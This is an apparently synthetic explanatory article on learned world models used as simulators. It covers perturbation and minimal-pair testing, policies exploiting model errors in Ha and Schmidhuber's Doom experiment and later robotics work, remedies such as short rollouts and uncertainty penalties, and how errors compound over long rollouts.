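# Learned World Models as Simulators: Testing Their Behaviour Under Perturbation

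## What a learned simulator is and what a perturbation test asks of it

A world model is a learned system that predicts the next states or observations of an environment, usually given the actions taken in it. Engineers train it on records of how the environment behaved, such as driving video, robot logs or weather measurements, and can then run it forward as a simulator. Robot software can try a grasp in the model before the arm moves, and a car company can test its driving software in a street scene that no car has encountered. An ordinary simulator follows rules that a programmer wrote, but a world model has only the regularities it learned from those records, and these are hard to identify and check.

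Watching a learned simulator's output is a weak check, because a predicted future can look convincing and still be wrong. A perturbation test makes one controlled change and compares how the prediction changes with how the real environment changes. The change, or perturbation, can be to the starting state, an action, a physical parameter such as friction, or a visual detail that should make no difference.

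A ball rolls down a board toward a thin wedge that splits the track in two. The ball's sideways offset from the edge of the wedge is m, measured in millimetres and positive to the right. The ball goes right if m is above zero and left if m is below zero. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests video models on physical situations of this form, in which the sign of one quantity decides the outcome, such as a box that overhangs a table edge by slightly too much or a ball slightly too wide for a gap.

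### From one step to a trajectory

The state of a system is the set of facts about it that, together with later actions and chance events, determine its future. For the ball, these are its position and velocity and the tilt of the board. An observation is what a sensor or camera shows of the state, such as one video frame. A single frame shows where the ball is but not how fast it moves, and a low-resolution camera may not show the offset at all. Many models compress each observation into a latent representation, a vector of numbers that encodes the observation or state. A millimetre of offset may change only a few pixels, so the compression can easily lose the offset, which decides the outcome.

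At the core of a world model is a one-step prediction:

P(next state | state, action)

The transition distribution gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the agent's action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) places it in a standard framework, the partially observable Markov decision process. In this framework, the environment has a hidden state, each action moves it to a new state with some probability, and a second distribution, P(observation | state), governs what the sensors show. The agent can't observe the state directly, so it has to keep a probability for each state the environment might be in and revise these as observations arrive. A video world model usually combines all of this in one step, predicting new video frames from old frames and actions.

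One step may cover a fraction of a second. For a longer future, the user feeds the predicted state back in as the new present state, along with the next action, and repeats. Over H steps the probabilities multiply:

P(s₁, …, s_H | s₀, a₀, …, a_{H−1}) = P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × P(s_H | s_{H−1}, a_{H−1})

Here s₀ is the starting state and a₀ the first action. A rollout is a trajectory that a model produces this way. In 1990, Thrun, Möller and Linden chained copies of a learned network like this to score plans. They explicitly assumed that each predicted state is a good estimate of the real one. In the fork example, a millimetre error is barely noticeable in most steps, which only move the ball a little further down the board, but at the wedge it can send the ball down the wrong track.

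A rollout can be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop rollout starts from a real history and follows a fixed list of actions. In a closed-loop rollout, an agent uses its policy, or rule for picking actions, to choose each action from the model's earlier output, so an early mistake alters later actions as well as later predictions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, observe that many models look strong open-loop but degrade sharply closed-loop.

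### A short history of the term

The idea of a world model predates machine learning. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions, and can try out alternatives on it before acting. He compared this model to Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but combines oscillations in the same way. In early AI, people wrote world models by hand. The world model in *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) was a list of logical statements about a robot's surroundings, and each action deleted some statements and added others. Learned world models existed by 1990, when Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, trained one neural network to predict the next input, including signals for pain and pleasure, from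 the previous input and action. He used it to train a second network that chose the actions. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 agent, which learned to act inside its own world model, made the term popular. The term has since been applied to large video generators, including Google DeepMind's Genie 4, which *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents as a real-time interactive world simulation. It is also used for systems that don't generate images, such as Yann LeCun's proposed joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the latent representation of a future observation instead of its pixels. Yu and colleagues count at least six kinds of research object that are now called world models.

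A perturbation test applies a standard that Craik illustrated with a tide machine. He wrote that a model has to work in the same way as the real object in the respects that matter for the purpose, but "need not resemble the real object pictorially".

### Plausible, accurate, and consistent under perturbation

A trajectory is plausible if it could occur in some situation resembling the one given, and accurate if it matches what the real system does from the given state and actions. A model of the fork could draw the board and the rolling ball perfectly but pick a side by a coin toss, regardless of the offset. Every video it made would be plausible, since balls do go both left and right, but it would be accurate only half the time.

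Someone who watches the model's videos one at a time will find nothing wrong with them. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, will do no better if it grades each video for realism. Luo and colleagues also note that a model can produce the same convincing rollout for two scenes whose true futures are opposite, and that scoring either video alone will not reveal the contradiction.

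Comparing a model's predictions on minimal pairs fixes this. A minimal pair is two nearly identical inputs whose correct futures differ, such as a ball at m = −1 and a ball at m = +1. The coin-toss model predicts each ball correctly half the time and both correctly a quarter of the time. A model that always sends the ball to the right also scores one half on single balls, but it never predicts both members of a pair correctly. The paired score therefore distinguishes two failures that get the same ordinary score.

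A perturbation test also needs controls in which the picture changes but the true future does not. Without them, a model could pass by switching its prediction between left and right whenever anything in the picture moves. Such a model would correctly switch between −1 and +1, but it would also switch between +1 and +3, where the shift is just as large and the ball goes right in both cases. A model is consistent under perturbation if its predictions change correctly when the true future changes and stay the same otherwise.

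A model that was accurate for every state and every action would also be consistent. Consistency is still worth testing separately because nobody can test every state, and recorded data may include few of the states that separate good models from bad ones. If 95 of 100 recorded balls started well to the right of the wedge, a model that always answers "right" would be accurate on at least 95% of them. A test that uses pairs of starting positions, one on each side of the wedge, would catch this model, because a model that ignores the offset gives the same answer for both positions and must get one wrong.

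Plausibility still has value. A film-maker who wants a ball rolling down a board may be content with either side, and Yu and colleagues accept visual quality as a proper target for a model meant only to generate video. But the same evidence is not enough for a model meant to guide a robot.

### When there is no single right future

So far the offset alone has determined which way the ball goes. Now suppose the board shakes, so that the ball reaches the wedge at m plus a random jolt, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. A ball that starts at m = +1 now goes right about 69% of the time, one at m = −1 about 31%, and one at m = +4 about 98%. A model run many times from m = +1 should therefore send the ball right in about 69% of runs and left in the rest. Predicting the average of the two outcomes would be worse than predicting either, because the average puts the ball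 on top of the wedge, where no ball ends up.

Scoring a model against one recording per start is misleading here. With the ball at +1, a model that always predicts "right" will agree with the recording 69% of the time, while a model that samples both sides in the true proportions will agree only about 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²). The first model scores higher even though it rules out a future that happens in nearly a third of cases, which a careful planner would want to prepare for. Yu and colleagues likewise object that logged-future scores can penalize valid alternatives in a stochastic setting. When chance is involved, consistency means that the proportions change correctly, with the share of outcomes to the right rising from 31% to 69% as the ball moves from −1 to +1.

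The coin-toss model's 50–50 prediction is exactly right at m = 0 on the shaking board. It is also right if the camera is too coarse to show the offset and balls start on either side equally often, because the input then does not contain the answer. Choosing at random is a fault only when the input contains the fact that decides the outcome, so test designers must first make sure that it does.

*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures of current models to sampling learned visual patterns instead of solving physical laws. The fork example suggests a narrower diagnosis. Sampling does no harm if the model samples from the futures of a ball at this offset, but the coin-toss model samples from the futures of balls in general. It still fits the one-step formula, in the sense that it assigns a probability to each next state. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) warns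 that many tasks satisfy such formulas without serving the purpose of a world model.

### What usually follows and what would follow

In a variation on the steady board example, a cup sits under one of the two exits. In every recording, an operator leans over the board, reads the offset, and places the cup where the ball will come out, so no ball is missed. The camera is too far away to show the offset, and half the balls leave through each exit.

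A model trained on these recordings will predict that the ball lands in the cup, which is correct for further recordings. It estimates P(future | history), which is what usually follows a history like this one while the people in the recordings go on acting as they did. A robot that has not seen the offset needs to know what happens if it puts the cup on the left, and in that case the ball lands in the cup half the time. This is P(future | history, do(actions)), where "do" marks an intervention, a perturbation that sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Here the operator's view of the ball usually determines the cup's position, but it no longer does when the robot chooses the position.

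Giving the model the action as an input does not by itself solve the problem. In the recordings a cup on the left is a perfect sign that the ball is about to go left, so

P(catch | cup left) = P(ball goes left | cup left) = 1,

whereas placing the cup has no influence on the ball, so

P(catch | do(cup left)) = P(ball goes left) = ½.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with the same structure. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the training data come from an expert who was told which is which. A model that picks a box at random and then treats its pick as if the expert had made it will predict with certainty that the box holds the prize, whichever box it picked. The paper calls this error a self-delusion, and it disappears when the hidden cause is observed. Once the history shows the offset, for example, the cup's position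 adds no information about the ball, and the two probabilities agree.

That agreement holds for the true probabilities, but a learned model has to estimate them from data. Even with a sharp camera, the recordings never show the cup on the wrong side, so the model has no example of a miss and must extrapolate. In 1990, Schmidhuber described a related problem called "deadlock", in which a controller keeps repeating one action, so its model can't learn what the other actions would do. Recording some runs with the cup placed at random would solve the problem for the fork model. Random actions are less suitable for collecting data from cars and surgical robots because they could injure people.

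### Kinds of perturbation and the correct response to each

What counts as a correct response depends on the thing that changes.

- The starting state. Move the ball from −1 to +1 and the predicted side must switch. Move it from +1 to +3 and the side must stay, though the ball's path should shift by two millimetres.
- An action. If the agent tips the board to the left halfway down, the balls that this push carries across the wedge should change sides and the others should not. The response has to match the effect of the push itself, and not whatever usually accompanied such pushes in the recordings.
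- A physical parameter. Tilt the whole board slightly to the right before the run, and the dividing offset moves, say from 0 to −2. Balls between −2 and 0 should now go right. The model needs some way to obtain the tilt, from the picture, from an explicit input or from the behaviour of earlier balls. Without one, the best it can give is a spread over the possible tilts.
- Irrelevant appearance. Paint the ball red, and the predicted side must not change. The predicted pixels must, since a red ball should stay red, so a test has to compare outcomes instead of frames.
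- The model's own accumulated error. Nobody chooses this one. In a rollout each slightly wrong prediction becomes the next starting point, and a tester can imitate the effect by adding errors of known size. The correct response is for the error to grow no faster than the real system would amplify the same difference. Near the wedge that may still be enough to send the ball the wrong way. If the error has produced something that is no possible state, such as a ball half merged with the board, there is no true future to match, and the most one can ask is that the rollout return to states that could exist.

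## Ha and Schmidhuber's agent trained inside its own world model

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained agents inside a world model, a learned copy of the video game Doom, and then tested them in the original game. Their best agent played the real game well. Others got near-perfect scores in the copy but did no better in the real game than an agent that moves at random.

### The three networks

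The agent consists of a vision network V, a memory network M and a controller C.

V is a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a short vector and reconstruct the image from that vector. A Doom frame, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, contains 12,288 colour values, which V reduces to a latent vector z of 64 numbers.

M is a recurrent network, which means that it carries a hidden state h, its memory of earlier inputs, from one step to the next. It takes the current z, the action a and the memory h, and outputs a probability distribution for the next z:

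P(z_{t+1} | a_t, z_t, h_t)

The distribution is a weighted mixture of five Gaussians (bell curves). A mixture suits events that either happen or don't, such as a monster firing. A single Gaussian would peak between the two outcomes, just as the average prediction leaves the ball on top of the wedge.

C is the policy. It multiplies z and h by a table of weights W and adds a constant b:

a_t = W [z_t h_t] + b

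In the Doom version, C outputs one number between −1 and 1. The bottom third of this range means "move left", the middle third "stay" and the top third "move right". C has one weight for each of the 64 numbers in z and the 1,024 numbers in M's memory, and no constant term, so it has 1,088 parameters. V has about 4.4 million and M about 1.7 million.

Ha and Schmidhuber deliberately made C this small because it has to learn from the score, while V and M can learn from recorded frames by gradient descent, without any reward. They tuned C with an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which needs only the final score of each game. It draws 64 candidate sets of weights, plays 16 games with each, shifts its search towards the candidates with the best average scores, and repeats.

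They first tried the design on a car racing game. The full agent averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game, while an agent without access to M's memory averaged 632. M's memory evidently contains useful information about what is coming. But C learned to drive in the real game, so the result gives little evidence about whether M can replace a game.

### Training inside the Doom model

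The Doom experiment does test this. It uses the scenario Take Cover, in which monsters across the room shoot fireballs and the player can only dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which an agent moved at random, and trained V and then M on the recordings. This time they also trained M to predict whether the player dies in the next frame. As they explain in the conference version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the virtual game ends whenever M's predicted probability of death exceeds 50%. They found this cutoff more stable than randomly sampling whether the player dies from that probability, because death is unlikely at any single step.

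M could now replace the game. M receives an action and produces a distribution over the next z. A program samples z from that distribution and checks whether the player has died, and the cycle repeats. No images need to be rendered, because C works directly on z and h. C was trained entirely in this loop, without any training on the real game.

The virtual game reproduced many features of the real one. The left action moved the player left, walls stopped the player, and several fireballs at once stayed on their paths. M failed to track the number of monsters, but dodging depends on where the fireballs are and hardly at all on how many monsters there are. The best controller still survived for 1,092 steps on average in the real game, compared with 820 for the top entry on the public leaderboard.

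### How the controller stopped the fireballs

In early experiments, C found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing during some virtual games. When a fireball did begin to form, C moved in a way that made it disappear. Players can't do this in the real Doom, so M was predicting an effect of C's movements that the actual game doesn't have.

M was trained only on random play, and a controller in training soon moves in ways that random play rarely produces. M's predictions for these movements were extrapolations, and some of them left out the fireballs. The evolution strategy kept whichever weights led to longer survival, whether the controller had dodged the fireballs or M had left them out.

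Ha and Schmidhuber think that access to M's hidden state, h, made the trick easier to find. They compare this access to letting a player see the game engine's internal memory. C reads h in both versions of the game. In the real game, h is only the agent's memory and changing it doesn't affect the monsters, but in the virtual game, h helps determine what they do next. If some pattern in h tends to come before a fireball, C can react to the pattern before anything shows on the screen and choose a movement that takes h somewhere else.

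### The temperature experiment

To remedy this, they made the virtual game more random. M outputs a distribution, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how the program samples from it. At τ = 1, the program uses the distribution as M learned it. A lower temperature narrows the Gaussians and shifts weight to the most likely one, and a higher temperature does the reverse.

Changing τ can have a large effect on rare events. Suppose M gives a weight of 0.9 to "no fireball" and 0.1 to "fireball". The program raises each weight to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1.15, the fireball's share rises from 10% to about 13%. At τ = 0.1, it drops to about three in ten billion. Ha and Schmidhuber found that at τ = 0.1 the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did.

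They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each on 100 real games. The ± figures are standard deviations between games.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

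At a temperature of 0.10, the controller scored close to the maximum in the model but did about as well as random movement in the real game. The paper calls it worse than random, but a gap of 17 steps is within the noise. A high score inside a model can therefore mean either that the policy is good or that the model is wrong, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

I would be careful about reading more into the table than that.

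The table covers only one game, and scores vary widely in most rows. The difference in real-game scores between temperatures 1.00 and 1.15 is about three standard errors, which is enough to separate those two controllers but doesn't show that a newly trained pair would rank in the same order. Ha and Schmidhuber also needed the real game to find the best temperature, since scores in the model were highest at 0.10. The model and real-game scores nearly agree at 1.30, but that doesn't make that model the most realistic, because the added randomness may have offset other ways in which M makes the game too easy.

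### Why optimisation finds a model's errors

The same thing can happen with any model and any method of improving a policy. Write J(π) for the real score of a policy π, and e(π) for the model's error about it. Training inside the model maximises the sum:

score in the model = J(π) + e(π)

A policy can do well on this sum because it is good or because it has a large error in its favour. Suppose that 1,000 policies all survive for exactly 500 steps in the real game, and that the model misjudges each by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 50. The errors average zero, but the top-scoring policy will appear to survive for about 660 steps. With only ten policies, the figure would be about 577, so a more thorough search raises the winner's apparent survival time even though its real survival time is still 500 steps.

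This works only because the model's error about a given policy is the same on every run. If the error changed at random, averaging over more runs would reduce it. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows this for learned rewards. With REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning method, reward noise with a mean of zero doesn't bias the updates, and the extra variance shrinks as the number of rollouts grows.

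Hand-written simulators have exploitable errors too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes hide-and-seek agents that learned to ride on boxes because the physics engine let them push themselves along without touching the ground. A programmer can fix an error like that by rewriting the rule, which isn't possible in a learned model because it has no separate rule for fireballs.

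*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that when an agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The proof is geometric. Unless a policy's real value and its value in the model always rise in the same directions, some small change to a policy raises one and lowers the other, so the model and the environment rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders.

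The theorem counts even tiny reversals, so by itself it doesn't say that exploitation will do harm. The paper therefore also asks when every reversal must be smaller than some tolerance ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a sufficient condition is

planning horizon < √(ε/δ)

where δ is the model's largest error in the probability of any next-step event. If δ is 0.01 and a reversal of one unit of reward is tolerable, the safe horizon is about ten steps. The difficulty is that δ is the worst error over all states and actions, including those missing from the data. A model like M, in which some movements extinguish fireballs, may have a δ close to 1, and then the guarantee covers little more than a single step.

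### Remedies

One remedy is to keep rollouts short. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, start each rollout from a state in the real data and run the model for only k steps. They prove that the real return (the total reward, with later rewards counting for less) is at least the return in these rollouts minus

2r [γ^{k+1}p/(1−γ)² + γ^k p/(1−γ) + km/(1−γ)]

Here r is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount per step of delay, p measures how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and m is the model's error under the new policy. As k grows, the terms with p shrink and the term with m grows proportionally, so a fairly accurate model is worth running for a few steps. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule raised k from 1 to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts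 did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. Returns in the model also tracked real returns closely, so the policy was apparently not exploiting the model's errors.

Janner and colleagues combined short rollouts with an ensemble, a set of N models that start from different random weights and train on different resamplings of the data. Each step of a rollout uses one member at random, so the effective prediction is the average

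P(s′ | s, a) = (1/N) Σ P_i(s′ | s, a)

An exploit that works in one member of an ensemble will often fail in the others. This protection is weaker when all the members share a gap in their training data, as ten copies of M would if they all learned from random play.

A third approach lowers the reward wherever the model is unsure:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, prove that if u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the penalised return in the model can't exceed the real return, so training raises a guaranteed minimum for the real return. In practice nobody has such a u. Yu and colleagues instead used the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts, which they say carries no guarantee. It also penalises real randomness,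 such as a monster that may or may not fire. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more targeted measure, disagreement between ensemble members, which reflects uncertainty caused by a lack of data.

The penalty usually helped. Yu, Thomas and colleagues compared their method with that of Janner and colleagues on 12 sets of recorded data from simulated robots, with no new data allowed, and their method had the higher average score on 11. On one set for a running robot, it scored 63.3 against 9.7, on a scale where 100 is expert level. On one Hopper set, it scored 23.7 against 56.0. It also did poorly where a single half-trained policy had produced all the data, perhaps because such data vary too little for a model to generalise from.

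The remaining remedy is to collect fresh data. The agent acts in the real environment with its current policy, the model trains on the results, the policy improves inside the updated model, and the cycle repeats. This tends to expose exploits, because the policy goes to the states where the model is wrong and the real outcomes become training data. Ha and Schmidhuber recommended this loop for harder tasks but went through it only once in their own experiments.

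### Dreamer and later agents

The Dreamer agents, developed in work led by Danijar Hafner, made this loop routine. DreamerV3 learns a recurrent latent world model from real experience, then uses imagined rollouts to train both its policy and a critic, a network that estimates future reward. DayDreamer does the same on physical robots. According to *Physical AI* (2026), DayDreamer keeps updating the model while the latest policy collects new experience, so the model can learn from errors that appear only in use.

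*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play of Minecraft, a game of mining and building. The agent never acted in the real game during training. It first learned a video world model, then learned a policy that imitated the players, and finally improved that policy by reinforcement learning inside the model.

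Several features of the design limit exploitation. Each rollout starts from a recorded situation. A penalty, β·KL(π ‖ π_prior) with β = 0.3, grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of the imitation policy, which keeps the agent near behaviour that the world model was trained on. The imitation policy learns from clips in which players complete a task, but the world model learns only from clips drawn evenly from all the recordings, "to avoid optimistic generations". A world model trained mostly on successes could learn, for example, that digging usually turns up diamonds.

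Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long real games and found a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to get diamonds from recorded data alone, and training inside the model improved on imitation, most of all for the hardest items. These results are good evidence that the policy learned more than tricks that work only inside the model. Hafner and colleagues also had a person attempt 16 tasks inside the model. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. This test is weaker evidence about exploitation, because a person trying to build a wall isn't searching millions of action sequences for a flaw. The model still has flaws, since its memory covers only 9.6 seconds and inventory items sometimes change over time.

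The clearest recent cases of policies exploiting a world model come from robotics. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot inside a video world model to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. In one simulated rollout, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grip. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. The researchers ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the model on the results. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, close to the 7 of 10 for a policy that imitated human demonstrations.

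The same experiment shows a weakness of uncertainty penalties. Amigo and colleagues also trained a smaller, DreamerV3-type world model, and measured the ratio of the spread of each model's sampled futures to their error. It was 0.665 for the large model and 0.275 for the small one, which they call "confidently wrong". A penalty based on that spread would be too small where it was needed.

Other groups use the same remedies. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies an uncertainty penalty to policies for real robots. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the model because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. *HaWMPO* (2026) keeps the model fixed and adjusts the training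 to account for hallucinated rollouts. On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, it reached an average success rate of 63.7%, compared with 48.7% for the policy before any training inside a world model and 56.8% for WMPO, an earlier method of such training.

Policies trained inside learned world models still exploit the models' errors. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports "world model hacking" in robot policies tuned inside a video model, where training can gradually push a policy towards the model's mistakes, so that its success rate rises in the model and falls in the real world. The usual check compares the return the model predicts with the return the policy actually gets. *Dream-MPC* (2026) did this for a simulated two-link pendulum and found only small differences, probably because its agent plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. The check requires runs in the real environment and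 covers only the policy tested, so further training in the same model can still produce a new exploit.

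## How errors build up when a model runs on its own predictions

A rollout can go wrong even when the actions are fixed in advance and no policy is exploiting the model's flaws, because small errors accumulate from step to step.

One-step training does not reveal how errors build up. The model predicts the next state from a recorded state and action, and training corrects the prediction against the recording. The next example starts from another recorded state, however bad the last prediction was. In a rollout, the model has to start each step from its own previous prediction. Suppose it blurs a ball slightly at step one. No recording contains a ball blurred in that way, so the model has to extrapolate at step two, and step three starts from a state even further from the training data. Researchers call this mismatch between training and rollout exposure bias.

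### The standard bound

Let d_k be the distance between the predicted and true states after k steps. Suppose a single step of the model is off by at most e, and a single step of the real dynamics multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L.

The error at step k+1 then has two parts. The model starts from the wrong place, and even a perfect model would turn the old error d_k into as much as L·d_k. The model also adds up to e of its own:

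d_{k+1} ≤ L·d_k + e

The rollout starts from a real state, so d₀ = 0. It follows that d₁ ≤ e, d₂ ≤ e + Le, d₃ ≤ e + Le + L²e, and after H steps

d_H ≤ e(1 + L + … + L^{H−1}) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1 the sum is simply He. With e = 0.01, the bound comes to:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

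At L = 0.9, old errors shrink as new ones are added, and the total never exceeds e/(1 − L) = 0.1. At L = 1.1, the error from the first step alone can grow about 107-fold by step 50. Small errors grow in a similar way in chaotic systems such as the weather.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proved an early version of the bound for models that predict probabilities. Later papers define L differently. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the L of the real dynamics, as above. Then e has to cover the states the rollout visits, including those with blurred balls, so an error measured on recordings may be much too small. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) uses the L of the learned model. Then e only has to cover states on the true trajectory, where a tester can measure it, but one-step training does little to keep the model's L close to the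 real one. With either definition, a low one-step error on test data doesn't guarantee a good rollout.

The bound is often much larger than the real error. It adds the errors as if they all pointed in the same direction, but with L = 1, 50 independent errors of 0.01 in random directions typically add up to about 0.07, not 0.5. It also uses the largest stretch anywhere. For the ball, L is near 1 on the open board and enormous at the wedge, so a single L gives a useless bound even for balls that never come near the wedge. Real errors also level off, because the error in the ball's position can't exceed the size of the board.

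*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) measured error growth on simple simulated physics tasks, such as a rolling or spinning body. The models received the full state, including velocities, for 10 true steps, then predicted the next 90 from the actions alone. MoSim, which computes each state only from the one before, had a mean squared error of about 0.0000001 on a rotation task, compared with 0.084 for the recurrent model from DreamerV3. But MoSim's error grew exponentially as the horizon lengthened, while the errors of three other designs grew less. Li and colleagues suggest that these three gradually lose information about the particular trajectory and rely on the general dynamics they have learned, so a flat error curve doesn't always mean that a model is following the trajectory well. On the spinning task the error even fell with time, probably because the object comes to rest.

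### Three failures that look alike

People often say that a long generated video "drifts", but the word covers three different failures.

One kind of error is drift in appearance, where colours become too strong, textures smear, and the board starts to warp. Viewers notice this at once, but the ball may still leave by the correct exit.

Another source of error is loss of hidden state. Suppose the camera turns away while the ball is rolling and turns back a few seconds later, when the ball should be in the cup. A model that keeps only its most recent frames has no record of the ball by then. It may leave the ball out, generate a new one, or put the old one back where it last appeared.

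The hardest failure to see is a rollout that stays sharp but drifts from the true path. The ball remains in view, but at each step the model moves it 0.05 millimetres too far to the right. After 40 steps, a ball that should still be at m = −1 is at m = +1. This error can only be caught by comparing the rollout with the true trajectory. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* makes a similar distinction between coherence from frame to frame and consistency of the world the frames depict.

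Curing the drift in appearance can make the departure from the true path worse. Suppose most recorded balls rolled about 10 millimetres to the right of the wedge, and the model keeps its pictures clean by moving each prediction 1% of the way towards that familiar case. A ball that should stay at −1 is then, after k steps, at

10 − 11 × 0.99^k

The ball that starts at −1 crosses to the wrong side at the tenth step and reaches about +3.3 by the fiftieth. Every frame looks like the training data, increasingly so as the rollout continues. The pull creates a one-step error of 0.11 millimetres, always in the same direction, even though it lowers the model's own L from 1 to 0.99. The bound gives 4.3 millimetres after 50 steps, and the actual error is that large. A ball that starts at +1 ends at about +4.6, so both members of the minimal pair go right.

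### Training on imperfect inputs

One remedy is to add random noise to the frames of real histories, making the training inputs about as flawed as the model's own output, and train the model to predict the clean continuation. The model learns to tolerate small flaws in its input, which can make it tolerate its own errors during a rollout.

Diffusion Forcing, which gives each part of a sequence its own noise level, takes a similar approach. In *SmallWorlds*, its error over 90 steps on the spinning task was 2.3, against 64.1 for an ordinary transformer. On the video game Pong, the errors were 333 and 546. The two models differ in more than the noise, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of noise alone. Noise can also make a model less precise. If the noise moves the ball by two millimetres, the model learns to disregard an offset of one. On the rotation task, where MoSim was nearly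 exact, Diffusion Forcing had an error of 0.0012, which *SmallWorlds* tentatively attributes to the accumulation of small deviations from the noise.

### Training on the model's own rollouts

A more direct remedy is to train the model the way people will use it. The model starts from a real state and predicts H steps, using each prediction as the input for the next. The trainer compares the result with the recording and adjusts the weights by propagating the error back through all H steps. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that this also changes how much each mistake counts. One-step training weighs every transition equally, but when L is above 1, an early mistake does far more damage to the endpoint than a late one, so a loss on the endpoint gives the early mistake more weight.

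Long chains are expensive to train, and their gradients tend to vanish or explode. Li and colleagues therefore built a model, DPWM, that reads the starting observation and the whole list of actions and predicts the endpoint in one pass. They compared it on simulated robots with ADM, trained to predict at most three steps ahead, and with MoSim. These are the mean squared errors for Hopper, on data from a skilled policy mixed with short stretches of random actions:

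| Steps ahead | DPWM | ADM | MoSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 5.42 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 14.93 | 30.26 |
| 200 | 2.72 | 15.36 | unstable |

The model with the worst one-step error is the best at every longer horizon. This advantage doesn't hold in every test. For a running robot under random actions, MoSim was still better at 200 steps (0.32 against 0.51). ADM also improved considerably when Li and colleagues retrained it on horizons of up to 100 steps, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the training objective rather than DPWM's design. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) had already reported that a model that predicts several steps directly beat a one-step model on a simulated moon landing.

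Predicting a distant step directly doesn't remove the difficulty. A map from the starting state to step 100 is harder to learn than a map to step 1, and an error in the starting state still grows where the real dynamics amplify small differences.

Self Forcing is a common way to train video models, and *MIND* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a world model. During training, the model generates each frame from its earlier generated frames, and the loss compares its videos, as a group, with those of a stronger teacher model. This works well against drift in appearance. It does much less to make the model follow the true sequence of events, because a video of a ball moving right can be typical even when the ball should have moved left.

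### Explicit memory

Neither kind of training helps if the model no longer has the information it needs. Many video models store features of earlier frames in a cache and look them up by attention, a mechanism that weighs stored items by their relevance to the current frame. To limit memory and computation, these models drop the oldest frames. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (Wu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) reports that simply keeping more frames doesn't solve the problem, because each stored frame carries a code for how long ago it occurred, and the lookup becomes unreliable once that time exceeds anything in training.

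WorldTrace works on a trained model without changing its weights. In the main experiments, the model could attend to six compressed frames at a time. WorldTrace keeps the two latest as they are and uses the other four places for older history. It fills these with distinctive views, such as the frame in which a new scene first appeared, and averages views that are nearly the same. It then gives each place a time code within the range used in training.

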